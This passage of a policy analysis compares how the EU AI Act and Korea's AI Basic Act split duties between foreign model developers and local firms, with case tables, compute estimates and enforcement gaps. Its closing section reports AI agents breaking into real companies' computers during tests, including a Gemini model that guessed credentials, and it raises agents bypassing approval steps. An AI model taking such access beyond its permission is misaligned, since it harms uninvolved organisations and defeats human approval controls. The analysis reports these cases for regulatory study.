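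The guidelines also cover a model that a company uses only in its own processes, if those processes are essential for a product or service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Other internal use of a developer's own model is exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A US developer that used its most capable model only inside its Dublin office could therefore have a provider's duties. In Korea, the same company could argue that it had not provided AI to anyone.

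A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. If the developer supplies the model to a company in the EU, it has already placed the model on the market. If the developer supplies it only to a company outside the EU, and that company then sells a product in the EU that contains the model, the guidelines treat the model as placed on the market at that point. The developer is still the provider.

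The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. The company that integrates the model and sells the system in the EU then becomes the model's provider. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, and the rule gives each one a provider, at least on paper.

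The table applies these rules to four cases, assuming that nobody changes the model enough to become its provider that way.

| Case | Provider of the model | Role of the firm that builds on it | Representative in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German firm calls a US model through an API | US developer | Provider of its system | The US developer needs one |
| A French firm runs Chinese open weights | Chinese developer | Provider of its system | The Chinese developer needs one, unless the open-source exemption applies |
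| An Italian firm uses a model whose developer excluded the EU | Italian firm | Provider of both the model and its system | None needed |
| A Korean company sells a product in the EU that runs on a US model | US developer, unless it excluded the EU | Provider of its system | The US developer needs one, and so does the Korean company if its product is high-risk |

A firm that builds a tool only for its own staff is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service for one's own use also counts as providing it. A firm that buys a finished product and uses it as intended is only a deployer.

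### A German firm calls a US model through an API

Suppose a software company in Munich sells a customer-service assistant that sends each question to a US developer's model. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines to mean that the developer has the duties for the model and the Munich company is unlikely to have any of them.

Article 53(1)(b) helps the Munich company most. It requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this duty also covers companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so the Munich company can ask for the information before it chooses a supplier. The Commission expects developers to offer it before anyone asks.

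The developer may still protect its trade secrets, and the minimum contents do not include test results. The duty is wider than the minimum list, so the Munich company could argue that it needs some results to understand the model's limits. Even with those results, it would have to test the assistant on its own customers' questions, which the developer has never seen.

Many European firms access US models through a cloud company. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), Schnurr describes platforms such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, which host models from several developers. The customer has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the developer. The lack of a contract with the developer should not affect the customer's right to information, because Article 53(1)(b) does not depend on a contract, but it may affect how quickly the customer gets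 an answer.

If the developer provides too little, the Munich company can complain to the AI Office, which opened a channel for this on 31 July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the complainant to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and to give reasons and enough information to assess the complaint. It can write in any official EU language. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, which may discourage a small company from complaining about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

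The US developer must also have an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests, including those about systems that contain the model. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the developer.

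The representative does not take over the developer's duties, but if it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. This makes it more than a point of contact. It is still of limited use to the Munich company, because Article 54 requires it to respond to the authorities and does not mention customers.

### A French firm runs Chinese open weights

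If a company in Paris downloads a Chinese developer's model and runs it on its own servers, the developer is the model's provider. The developer became the provider when it first made the weights available for download in the EU, and the company does not become the provider by running the model.

European firms have reasons to choose open-weight Chinese models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张, 2026), an article on Chinese developers' choices in Europe, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. The Estonian company Floxy reportedly cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Open weights also protect a firm from suddenly losing access, a risk that became more visible in June 2026, when US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

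The developer's duties depend on whether the open-source exemption applies. To qualify, the developer must release the model under an open licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but it may not charge for the model itself. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

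If the exemption applies, the Chinese developer does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office, prepare information for companies like the one in Paris, or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Commission reasons that open weights reveal a lot about a model but little about its training data.

The Paris company can therefore examine the model more closely than the Munich company can, but it has no right to information under Article 53(1)(b) and must rely on what the developer publishes. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must at least describe the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

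The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. The developer then has all the duties, including those towards the Paris company, however open its licence is. 张 writes that this applies to leading Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the Act's presumption depends on compute and not on size. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP only after about 24 trillion tokens:

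D = 10^25 / (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13

The same model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and could keep the exemption, unless the Commission designated it. Many large models also use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers the figure. The Paris company can estimate the figure if the developer publishes the parameter and token counts. If the developer does not publish them, the company may be unable to tell whether it has a right to the documentation.

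### An Italian firm uses a model whose developer excluded the EU

Some developers have tried to use their licences to keep their models out of Europe. Tencent's 2025 licence for its open-weight model Hunyuan-A13B does not cover the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. If a company in Milan builds such a model into a product for European customers, it breaks the licence and, on the Commission's interpretation, becomes the model's provider.

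The Milan company would then need technical documentation for a model it did not train, a policy for copyrighted material others collected, and a summary of training data it has never seen. A company that heavily modifies a model has to document only its own change, but the Milan company has not changed the model, so its duties can't be limited in this way. The open-source exemption doesn't apply either, because a licence that bars Europeans is not free and open-source under the guidelines. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and manage that risk.

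The firm could hardly meet these duties without the developer's help, and a developer that wants to avoid the EU is unlikely to give it. In practice, the rule nearly bans excluded models from European products.

Some licences restrict a model's use in the EU without excluding it entirely. Meta's 2025 terms for the multimodal models in its Llama 4 family withhold the licence from companies based in the EU, but let European customers use products that contain the models. If a company in Seoul sold such a product in the EU, Meta would probably still be the model's provider.

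The guidelines also state the exclusion rule only for models that the developer first supplied outside the EU. If people in the EU can download the weights from a public page, one could argue that the developer supplied the model there despite its licence. A developer that wants its exclusion to hold would be wise to block downloads and accounts from the EU as well.

A court could also reject the Commission's reading on a more basic ground. The Act requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the Milan company did neither. But if the developer were not the provider either, because it never chose to supply the EU, nobody would have a provider's duties for a model in everyday use there. That would conflict with the purpose of the chapter on models, which is probably the best argument for the Commission's reading.

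### A Korean company sells a product in the EU that runs on a US model

Suppose a company in Seoul sells hiring software to employers in Austria, and the software runs on a US developer's model. The Act treats the Korean company as the system's provider even though it is outside the EU. Keeping the software on servers in Seoul would not exempt the company, because the Act also covers foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the EU, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page shows.

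If the US developer already sells API access in Europe, the Korean product does not change the developer's duties. The rule on integration matters if the developer has so far supplied the model only outside the EU. The Korean company's first sale in Austria then places the model on the EU market, and the developer may acquire duties because of a sale it did not know about. To prevent this, the developer has to clearly exclude the EU in its terms with customers in Korea and elsewhere.

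If it does, and the Korean company sells in Austria anyway, the Korean company becomes the provider of both the model and the hiring software. It would be in the same position as the Milan company, but would also have to appoint an authorised representative for the model.

The Korean company will need its own representative for the hiring software once the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment start to apply in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 22* page sets out this duty for providers from outside the EU. A regulator in Vienna might then deal with the Korean company's representative about the software, while the AI Office dealt with the US developer's representative about the model. The Korean company would not need a representative for an ordinary translation app.

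*EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, who expects the EU AI Act to have little immediate effect because Korean companies have been considering the issues it raises for some time. Park Jung-ho, an executive at a Korean AI company, expects the compliance burden on exporters to grow. Both may be right, since the rules for high-risk systems are still a year away.

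### What a firm owes for its own product

A firm has to follow the rules for its system whatever model it uses. The Act's bans already apply, as do most of its transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Besides the chatbot duty already described, the provider of a system that generates content must mark the output so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Deployers must label deepfakes.

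Some of this depends on the foreign developer. Slaughter and May points out that companies will need to build some of the technical solutions into the model, and that a separate version for one region is often too expensive. The firm also expects that some AI providers may delay or withhold features from European customers. The Munich company has the duty to mark text, but its supplier may not mark it in the required way.

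The duties for high-risk systems are much heavier, and Article 25 can transfer them from one company to another. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

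If a retailer in Hamburg buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants, the retailer has changed the chatbot's purpose and will have a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply. The chatbot's original maker is no longer the provider of that system but must help the retailer. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known failures and, where relevant, access for testing.

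The maker does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. The retailer would then have all the duties and no right to the maker's help. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, says that a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to keep high-risk uses out of a system's intended purpose if the maker's examples promote them. If the maker advertises its chatbot to recruiters, it could be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

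Article 25 transfers responsibility for the system but not for the model. If a retailer changes the purpose of a chatbot that runs on a US developer's model, that developer is still the model's provider.

Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. This fits poorly with the open-source exemption in Article 53. If the Paris company builds a hiring tool on exempt Chinese weights, Article 53 does not require the developer to prepare any documentation for the company, yet Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information the company needs. The developer may not know that the Paris company exists, and it has little reason to sign.

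Similar problems arise with other suppliers. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that uses an online search engine. The search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and getting its written agreement would be difficult. He also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses, such as medical treatment, if they find their duties excessive or unclear. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Microsoft. The concern is still reasonable, because a supplier with thousands of customers can easily turn away the few that need special help.

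The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for these agreements. In June 2026 it was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### A developer that neither complies nor excludes the EU

These arrangements depend heavily on the foreign developer's cooperation. Suppose the Chinese developer in the French case never excluded the EU, but publishes no training summary and ignores the AI Office's letters. The developer is still the model's provider under the Commission's interpretation, so the Paris company does not take over the developer's duties. The AI Office has to enforce those duties against a company that may have no staff, property or representative in the EU.

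This leaves the Paris company better off than the Milan company. The Milan company is responsible for everything because its developer openly excluded the EU, while the Paris company has no duties for the model because its developer did nothing. A firm that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has some reason to prefer a developer that ignores the EU to one that clearly excludes it.

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, EU product law usually makes the importer check the product. The AI Act has an importer role for AI systems but not for models, so no company in the EU has to check whether a foreign developer has met its duties before building on its model. A duty to look for a training summary and, where required, a representative would take the Paris company very little work and would be much easier to meet than the Milan company's duties.

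The AI Office has strong formal powers, including the power to require the developer to withdraw or recall the model. A developer that complies can end access for European customers who use the model through an API, but customers who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. The powers in the chapter on models are directed at the developer, as the model's provider, and not at its customers. A national authority could act against the Paris company's product only if the product itself broke the rules for systems.

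Evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, reports on a search for the training summaries that all providers must publish, including open-source ones. The group found 39 and concluded that about 20 more were missing, not counting models whose providers have until August 2027. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary the group could find, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models.

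The researchers had trouble finding some of the summaries, so they may have missed a few. They also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, so non-compliance was not limited to China. Still, they found only one summary from Chinese developers, whose models European firms increasingly use. 张 also notes that no major Chinese model developer was among the roughly 190 signatories of the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, though this is weaker evidence because signing is voluntary.

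The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. One asked selected developers of advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training summaries. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether any of the missing Chinese developers received or answered a request.

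The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. A unit this small may prefer to work with developers that reply.

Data protection law offers a discouraging precedent. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The order covered the chatbot but not the model's weights, which anyone could still download. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study from January 2026, concludes that such measures protected Europeans from a service with documented failings, but that the episode showed how weakly European data protection law is enforced abroad.

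European firms may also build on such models without realising it. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about "open-source" software that relies heavily on Chinese AI. A firm that does not know whose model its software uses cannot check whether the developer has published a training summary or whether the model's licence excludes the EU.

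## Who is responsible when a Korean firm builds on a foreign model?

MSIT reads the AI Basic Act as giving the foreign developer the Article 32 safety duties and requiring the Korean firm to tell its customers that they are using AI. This division resembles the EU's, but the Act applies to foreign companies through only one general article and has no detailed rules on when a foreign model enters the Korean market. MSIT also has much weaker means than the EU of making a foreign developer comply.

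### Does a foreign developer "provide" AI in Korea?

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. According to *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), a column by a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, the Act covers a company with no server or office in Korea if it offers a service with a Korean-language interface or earns money from Korean users.

Those examples involve companies that deal with Korean users directly. A developer that only sells API access to a Korean firm, or only posts weights on a download page, may have no contact with the people who use the final product. The Act binds such a developer only if its conduct affects Korea and it is an AI business operator, which for a developer means that it both develops and "provides" AI.

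A developer that offers its model through an API probably meets both conditions. The Act defines an AI-using business operator as one that uses AI "provided by an AI developer", so supplying AI to another company counts as providing it. The Korean firm that pays for access is part of the Korean market, and its customers are users in Korea.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the model has open weights. According to the article by Eichen that ZwillGen republished, an AI-using business operator can obtain its AI directly or indirectly from a developer, which suggests that downloading the weights from another company's repository would count. But Article 32 applies to AI systems, and the developer could argue that its weights are only a component and that the Korean firm provides the system. Article 4 weakens this argument because a popular open model clearly affects the Korean market,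 but that effect does not turn the model's weights into a system.

A developer might also try to keep its model out of Korea. The Tencent licence that excludes the EU also excludes South Korea. If an EU firm used such a model anyway, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. Lawyers' accounts of the Korean Act mention no similar rule, and a Korean firm that ignored the licence would not have developed anything. If a court accepted that the developer had not provided AI in Korea, the Article 32 duties might fall on nobody.

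### The domestic agent

Article 36 requires some foreign operators without an address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic agent there. Under Article 29 of the decree, a company needs one if it meets any of these triggers:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least KRW 1 trillion, or about $662 million at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least KRW 10 billion, about $6.6 million.
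- It had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- MSIT has fined it under the Act for disobeying a suspension or corrective order.

The first trigger is based on the whole company's revenue, according to Asia Business Daily's report on the draft decree. Companies convert foreign revenue at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a business with a steady $700 million a year would be below the trigger at 1,400 won to the dollar and above it at 1,450.

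It is less clear whether the second trigger counts worldwide revenue or only revenue from Korea. At a seminar in August 2026, 이 described it as revenue from AI services in Korea, designed to include mid-sized foreign companies with significant earnings there. But the same lawyer's column and Park both give the decree's wording without that limit. If worldwide revenue counts, almost any developer that sells access to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will need an agent, whereas a developer with few Korean customers may not need one if only Korean revenue counts.

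Having a Korean subsidiary does not necessarily remove the duty. An MSIT official told ZDNet Korea reporter 이 that it matters more who actually runs the service. If the head office abroad runs it, the company may still need an agent.

For Article 32, the agent submits the results of the developer's safety work to MSIT. The agent also handles requests to confirm whether AI is high-impact and supports the measures for high-impact AI, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The developer must still assess and manage the model's risks itself. The agent's tasks do not expressly include reporting safety accidents, so the 24-hour notification in the draft Notice might remain the developer's job.

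The agent can be a person or a company. It does not have to be Korean, but MSIT's help desk expects it to communicate fluently in Korean. The foreign company must give the agent's contact details to MSIT and publish them online.

If the agent breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, Article 36(3) treats the breach as the foreign company's own. For example, if a law firm acting as agent fails to submit a developer's results, the developer is in breach. Cooley describes the agent as "legally responsible" for responding to government inquiries and safety reports, but this does not replace the foreign company's responsibility. Like the EU's authorised representative, the agent deals with the authorities, and its listed tasks do not include answering questions from Korean firms that build on the model.

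### Who has appointed an agent?

According to 이, Anthropic was the only company that had both appointed an agent and reported it to MSIT by 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect. Google had filed an application and was supplementing it, while OpenAI had not completed the process. Son reported for DigitalToday in spring 2026 that Anthropic had named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its agent, with a legal executive from its headquarters as the representative.

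An MSIT official told Son that OpenAI also needed an agent. The official thought companies were less concerned about the penalty than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. They were still working out details such as how much authority an agent should have. People in the industry told 이 that the large companies were already discussing the Act with the government and did not see appointing an agent as urgent.

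MSIT planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 to ask about the delays. A government agency has commissioned a study to define the agent's tasks more precisely. A bill from May 2026 would favor Korean subsidiaries as agents. Some in the industry think foreign companies are waiting to see whether the rules change.

Neither report mentions a company that has submitted Article 32 results. If a developer determined on the day the Act took effect that its AI was covered, it should have submitted its results by late April 2026 under the three-month deadline in ZwillGen's article. The Act requires companies to submit results to MSIT but not to publish them, so a company may have complied without the public knowing.

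### Four cases

The table separates what the Act and decree settle from what depends on MSIT's guidance or on inference. It covers the case where the AI meets all three conditions of Article 32 and the firm leaves the model's weights unchanged.

| Case | Settled by the Act or decree | Guidance or inference |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean firm sells a chatbot on a US model's API | The Korean firm is an AI business operator | Only the US developer has the Article 32 duties |
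| A Korean firm hosts Chinese open weights | The Korean firm is an AI business operator | The Chinese developer provides an AI system in Korea and has the Article 32 duties |
| The foreign developer meets no trigger | It needs no agent, but its other duties do not change | MSIT can make it comply without a contact in Korea |
| A European firm sells its product in Korea | The Act covers the European firm, which may need its own agent | The Act also covers a developer that supplies the firm only in Europe |

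A Korean company that runs a chatbot on a US model's API is close to the standard example of an AI-using business operator in 이 (2026), *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, another column from Hwawoo. In that example, a company connects an outside language model's API to its online shop's customer-service chatbot. On MSIT's reading, the company has no duties under Article 32, and the US developer has all of them.

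The Korean company cannot rely on this completely, because MSIT's guidance does not bind the courts.

The guidance also has an exception that can apply even when nobody has retrained the model. According to ZwillGen's article, a downstream company can become responsible under Article 32 by substantially modifying a system, for example by integrating it with high-impact AI or changing its deployment environment in a way that expands its use. A firm that connected a foreign model's API to software for running trains might meet this test, though one that used the same API for a shop's chatbot probably would not. MSIT may still narrow what counts as a substantial modification.

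If the chatbot has 1.5 million users a day, it is unclear whether they count towards the US developer's one-million-user trigger, because they use its model through the Korean firm's service. This makes no difference for the largest US developers, whose revenue is far above the other triggers, but it could for a smaller one.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a firm in Busan downloads them and sells an assistant that runs on the model, hosted on Korean servers. Under MSIT's reading, the Chinese developer would have the Article 32 duties. Monitoring accidents is even harder for this developer than for one that sells API access, because it does not run the model and may never have heard of the Busan firm.

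The literal text supports a different result, because the Busan firm is an AI business operator and provides a complete AI system containing a model above the threshold. The firm would then have to monitor accidents in its own assistant, which it can do, but also take responsibility for training it had no part in.

Whether the Chinese developer needs an agent depends mostly on its other business. Free weights earn no revenue, and the developer may be unable to count the people who use other companies' products built on them. A large e-commerce group would meet the KRW 1 trillion revenue threshold anyway, while a small laboratory that only publishes weights might meet none of the criteria for needing an agent.

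The triggers determine only whether a company needs an agent. A developer that meets none of them still has the Article 32 duties if its AI is covered, and must submit its results to MSIT itself. Few developers that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would fall below every trigger, but a new or research-focused one might.

A fast-growing company can also fall outside the triggers for a while because they use the previous year's figures. If its service opened in January 2027 and soon had three million daily users in Korea, it would not meet the user trigger until January 2028, based on its users from October to December 2027. The company might need an agent earlier because of its 2026 revenue.

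The fourth trigger can cover a small developer that refuses to cooperate, but only slowly. MSIT must first find a breach, issue an order to a company with no contact in Korea, establish that the company disobeyed it, and fine the company. The Korean firm does not take over the developer's duties in the meantime. Lawyers' lists of duties for AI-using business operators do not include checking whether the developer has an agent or has submitted anything.

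A company in Lyon that sells Korean shops a customer-service assistant built on a US model's API is an AI-using business operator, even if it has no office in Korea. It has the same duties towards its Korean customers as a company in Seoul. If it meets a trigger for appointing an agent, it needs its own, because the US developer's agent does not represent it.

If the assistant is an ordinary chatbot, the Lyon company may have to appoint an agent that never submits a document. One of the agent's three tasks concerns Article 32, which MSIT applies to developers, and the other two concern high-impact AI.

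The US developer's position is clear enough if it also sells API access in Korea. If it sells only in Europe, its position depends on how broadly "affects" in Article 4 is read. A broad reading would include the developer because Koreans are using its model. A narrower reading might require the developer to know, or at least expect, that its customer would sell in Korea. The EU's guidelines have a specific rule on integration for the reverse case, but the Korean Act leaves this one to interpretation.

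EU law normally entitles the Lyon company to information about the model, which it can also use to prepare for Korea. Article 32 gives a Korean competitor no such right, so the competitor depends on its contract unless it also sells in the EU.

### What the local firm owes anyway

The firm that sells the product has duties of its own, however small the model. The first is to tell users in advance that its product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. The firm can do this in the terms of service, in a manual, on the packaging or on the screen. The International Trade Administration advises US companies to prepare these notices in Korean.

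The firm must also label what generative AI produces. If users see the output only inside the service, a logo or notice in the interface is enough. Files that users can download or share need their own label, which may be visible or machine-readable. A firm that relies on machine-readable labels must also show users a notice once. Deepfakes always need a clear notice, although a work of art may carry a less intrusive one. The firm is exempt from some or all of these duties if its use of AI is obvious or only for internal work.

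A Korean firm can do most of this without help from the model's developer, because it can choose visible labels. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would require AI developers to add machine-readable marks, and companies that offer services built on their AI to add labels that users can recognise. The bill would free the Korean firm from a technical task, but the machine-readable marks would then depend on foreign developers' compliance.

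Companies have had trouble with these rules. The Electronic Times reported that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency.

The other duties depend on what the product does. Before launch, the firm must check whether its product is high-impact, as products in fields such as hiring, lending and medical care can be. Under MSIT's guidance, a product usually is not high-impact if a qualified person properly reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. Park reports that MSIT sees few current uses that qualify, apart from self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which can drive without human help under set conditions.

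If the product qualifies as high-impact, the firm must plan how to manage risk, explain results and protect users. It must also arrange human oversight and keep records for five years. As an AI-using business operator, the firm could rely on the developer for some of this, but building the product may change its role. According to ZwillGen's article, MSIT's guidance treats a company that integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer, with both sets of duties.

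If a Seoul company's software uses a US model's API to screen loan applications automatically, the company would, as a developer, have to document the system's architecture and training data, although it has never seen the US model's data. The Act softens this duty by requiring explanations only as far as technically feasible. But a firm may adopt its supplier's measures only if it has not materially changed the system, so the company might be unable to rely on them.

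Korean internet companies fear similar problems from a separate law on AI user protection that the media regulator is preparing. At a forum on 30 November 2026, Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that service companies could become responsible for technical elements they cannot change (inews24). The proposal also includes a domestic agent requirement, so a foreign company might eventually need an agent under each law.

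### Enforcing Article 32 abroad

MSIT can demand information, inspect companies, and issue corrective and suspension orders. It can immediately fine a company for failing to give advance notice of AI or failing to appoint an agent. For labelling and high-impact duties, as for Article 32, it can fine a company only for disobeying an order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes this sequence of an order followed by a fine for high-impact AI.

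The decree sets the fine for not appointing an agent at KRW 20 million, about $13,000, whether it is the company's first breach or its third. According to 이, Korean fines normally rise with each repeated breach.

For a developer with annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion, the Act's maximum fine of KRW 30 million is 0.003% of revenue, while the EU's 3% limit would be KRW 30 billion, a thousand times as much. A developer with no assets in Korea might also refuse to pay, and MSIT would probably need foreign help to collect the money. The agent gives MSIT somebody to contact but does not solve the problem of collecting a fine.

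A suspension order could deprive a developer that sells API access of its Korean customers, but it would also cut off every Korean firm that builds on the model. MSIT would have to weigh the harm to those firms and the diplomatic consequences of acting against a US company. Park writes that the government has considered US technology companies' views carefully because of trade, the alliance with the United States and Korea's need for their technology.

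A suspension order would achieve much less against a developer that only publishes weights. The developer could take down its download page, but the Busan firm would still have its copy. MSIT could act against the Busan firm only if the firm had broken a duty of its own, and MSIT reads Article 32 as imposing none on the firm.

During the grace period, which lasts until at least 22 January 2027, MSIT investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers disagree about whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it does, while ZwillGen's article warns that MSIT can still issue them. Both may be right, because MSIT could keep the power but announce that it will rarely use it. The MSIT official who spoke to Son said the government had deferred only punishment and companies already had to comply. But a foreign developer that missed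 its Article 32 deadline or appointed no agent in 2026 had little reason to expect a fine that year.

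## Is it better to regulate the model or the system?

A law probably needs to regulate both, because each choice covers risks that the other misses. Rules for models suit dangers that come from training, such as the ability to break into computers, while rules for systems suit dangers that come from how a company uses a model, such as which files and accounts it lets the model reach. Neither choice settles when the duties should begin, a question that became urgent in 2026, when AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

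### The case for models

A model acquires most of its dangerous abilities in training. If a company's model learns to find and exploit security flaws, every product built on it contains that ability, whatever the product is for. The company can test for the ability before releasing the model, and if the result is bad, it can train the model further or withhold it.

A small number of models is also easier to supervise than the far larger number of products built on them. Even if the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows as forecast and the AI Office's evaluation unit stays at its August 2026 size, the unit would have fewer than five such models per person at the end of 2028.

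The software trade association BSA argues that each company should be accountable only for risks "within its knowledge and control". On that principle, company A, which trained a model, should be responsible for what the model learned in training. The principle also makes company B, which builds a medical app on A's model, responsible for the parts of the app it controls. A law that regulated only models would not cover those parts.

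A's tests are also limited because A doesn't know what its customers will connect to the model. Testing the model without tools may underestimate what it can do in a product that has them, while testing it with every available tool exaggerates the danger of a simple translation app.

### The case for systems

The same weights can be fairly safe in one system and dangerous in another. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the models developers release with the versions they use internally. The public version usually refuses harmful requests and has content filters. Inside the company, researchers often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and they may let it read private code, change experiments or start training runs. The paper concludes that the risks can differ substantially even when both versions come from the same underlying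 model.

Run-time computation is another reason to look at the system. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a short answer and a long task for an agent compare as follows:

Short answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

Agent's task of 10 million tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

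The agent uses 10,000 times as much computation as the short answer and may solve problems that a short answer could not. But if training took 10^25 FLOP, the agent's task adds only one five-millionth of that, and it does not count toward a training-compute threshold anyway.

Park, the law professor who criticises the Korean Act, therefore wants the government to reconsider its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He argues that run-time computation is now as vital to a model's abilities as training. He cites a paper by Snell and colleagues, who found that extra run-time computation could let a small model outperform one 14 times larger on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, more training helped more. These findings weaken the case for a training threshold without removing it, since training still limits what extra run-time computation can achieve.

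Adding run-time computation to the training total would be a poor solution, because the total would then mostly measure how much the model is used. If customers requested a billion short answers a day, the model would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in 50 days without becoming any more capable. A limit on computation per task would make more sense, but whoever runs the model would have to apply it, which is A if B uses an API and B if it has downloaded the weights.

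*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Korea should regulate systems. ITIF considers training compute an unreliable predictor of risk and wants the National Assembly to remove it from Article 32. The country's AI safety institute would instead test AI already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. Ministries would set measurable results for AI in their own fields. The health ministry, for example, would decide how well a medical system must perform.

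This plan would give regulators evidence from real use, including incidents that A might never hear about. Its main weakness is that testing starts after release. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the first serious failure may be the kind of attack the law was meant to prevent. A model that its developer never releases would not be tested at all.

ITIF also proposes a narrower definition of an AI system, as one that makes inferences using "parameters unknown to the provider or user". Anyone can read the parameters of an open-weight model, so the definition, read literally, might exclude many of the most widely used models. ITIF presumably means that people do not understand what the parameters do, which is a property of the model rather than the application around it.

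### What AI agents change

Agents make it harder to separate the two kinds of risk. If B turns its medical app into an agent that can order tests and prescribe drugs, an error in a summary can lead to a wrong prescription before a doctor has read the summary. B creates this danger by giving the agent permission to act, and can reduce it by requiring a doctor's approval. But A's training determines how often the agent misreads a record and whether it tries to bypass that approval.

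Both the model and the system it ran in contributed to an incident that Google disclosed in September 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed the test allowed it to use. The model's skill came from training, while the test setup gave it a route to the companies. A closed network would have prevented the break-ins whatever the model believed. Even on an open network, a model that checked whether it had permission might also have prevented them.

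The EU's division fits this case reasonably well, since an agent is normally a system with a regulated model inside. *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report on agents under the AI Act by Oueslati and Staes-Polet for the think tank The Future Society, proposes dividing the work along the supply chain. Model providers would build the basic controls, system providers would adapt them to their product, and deployers would apply them in use. For the medical agent, A might build a way to stop the model mid-task, B would decide which actions need approval, and the clinic would make sure a doctor checks them.

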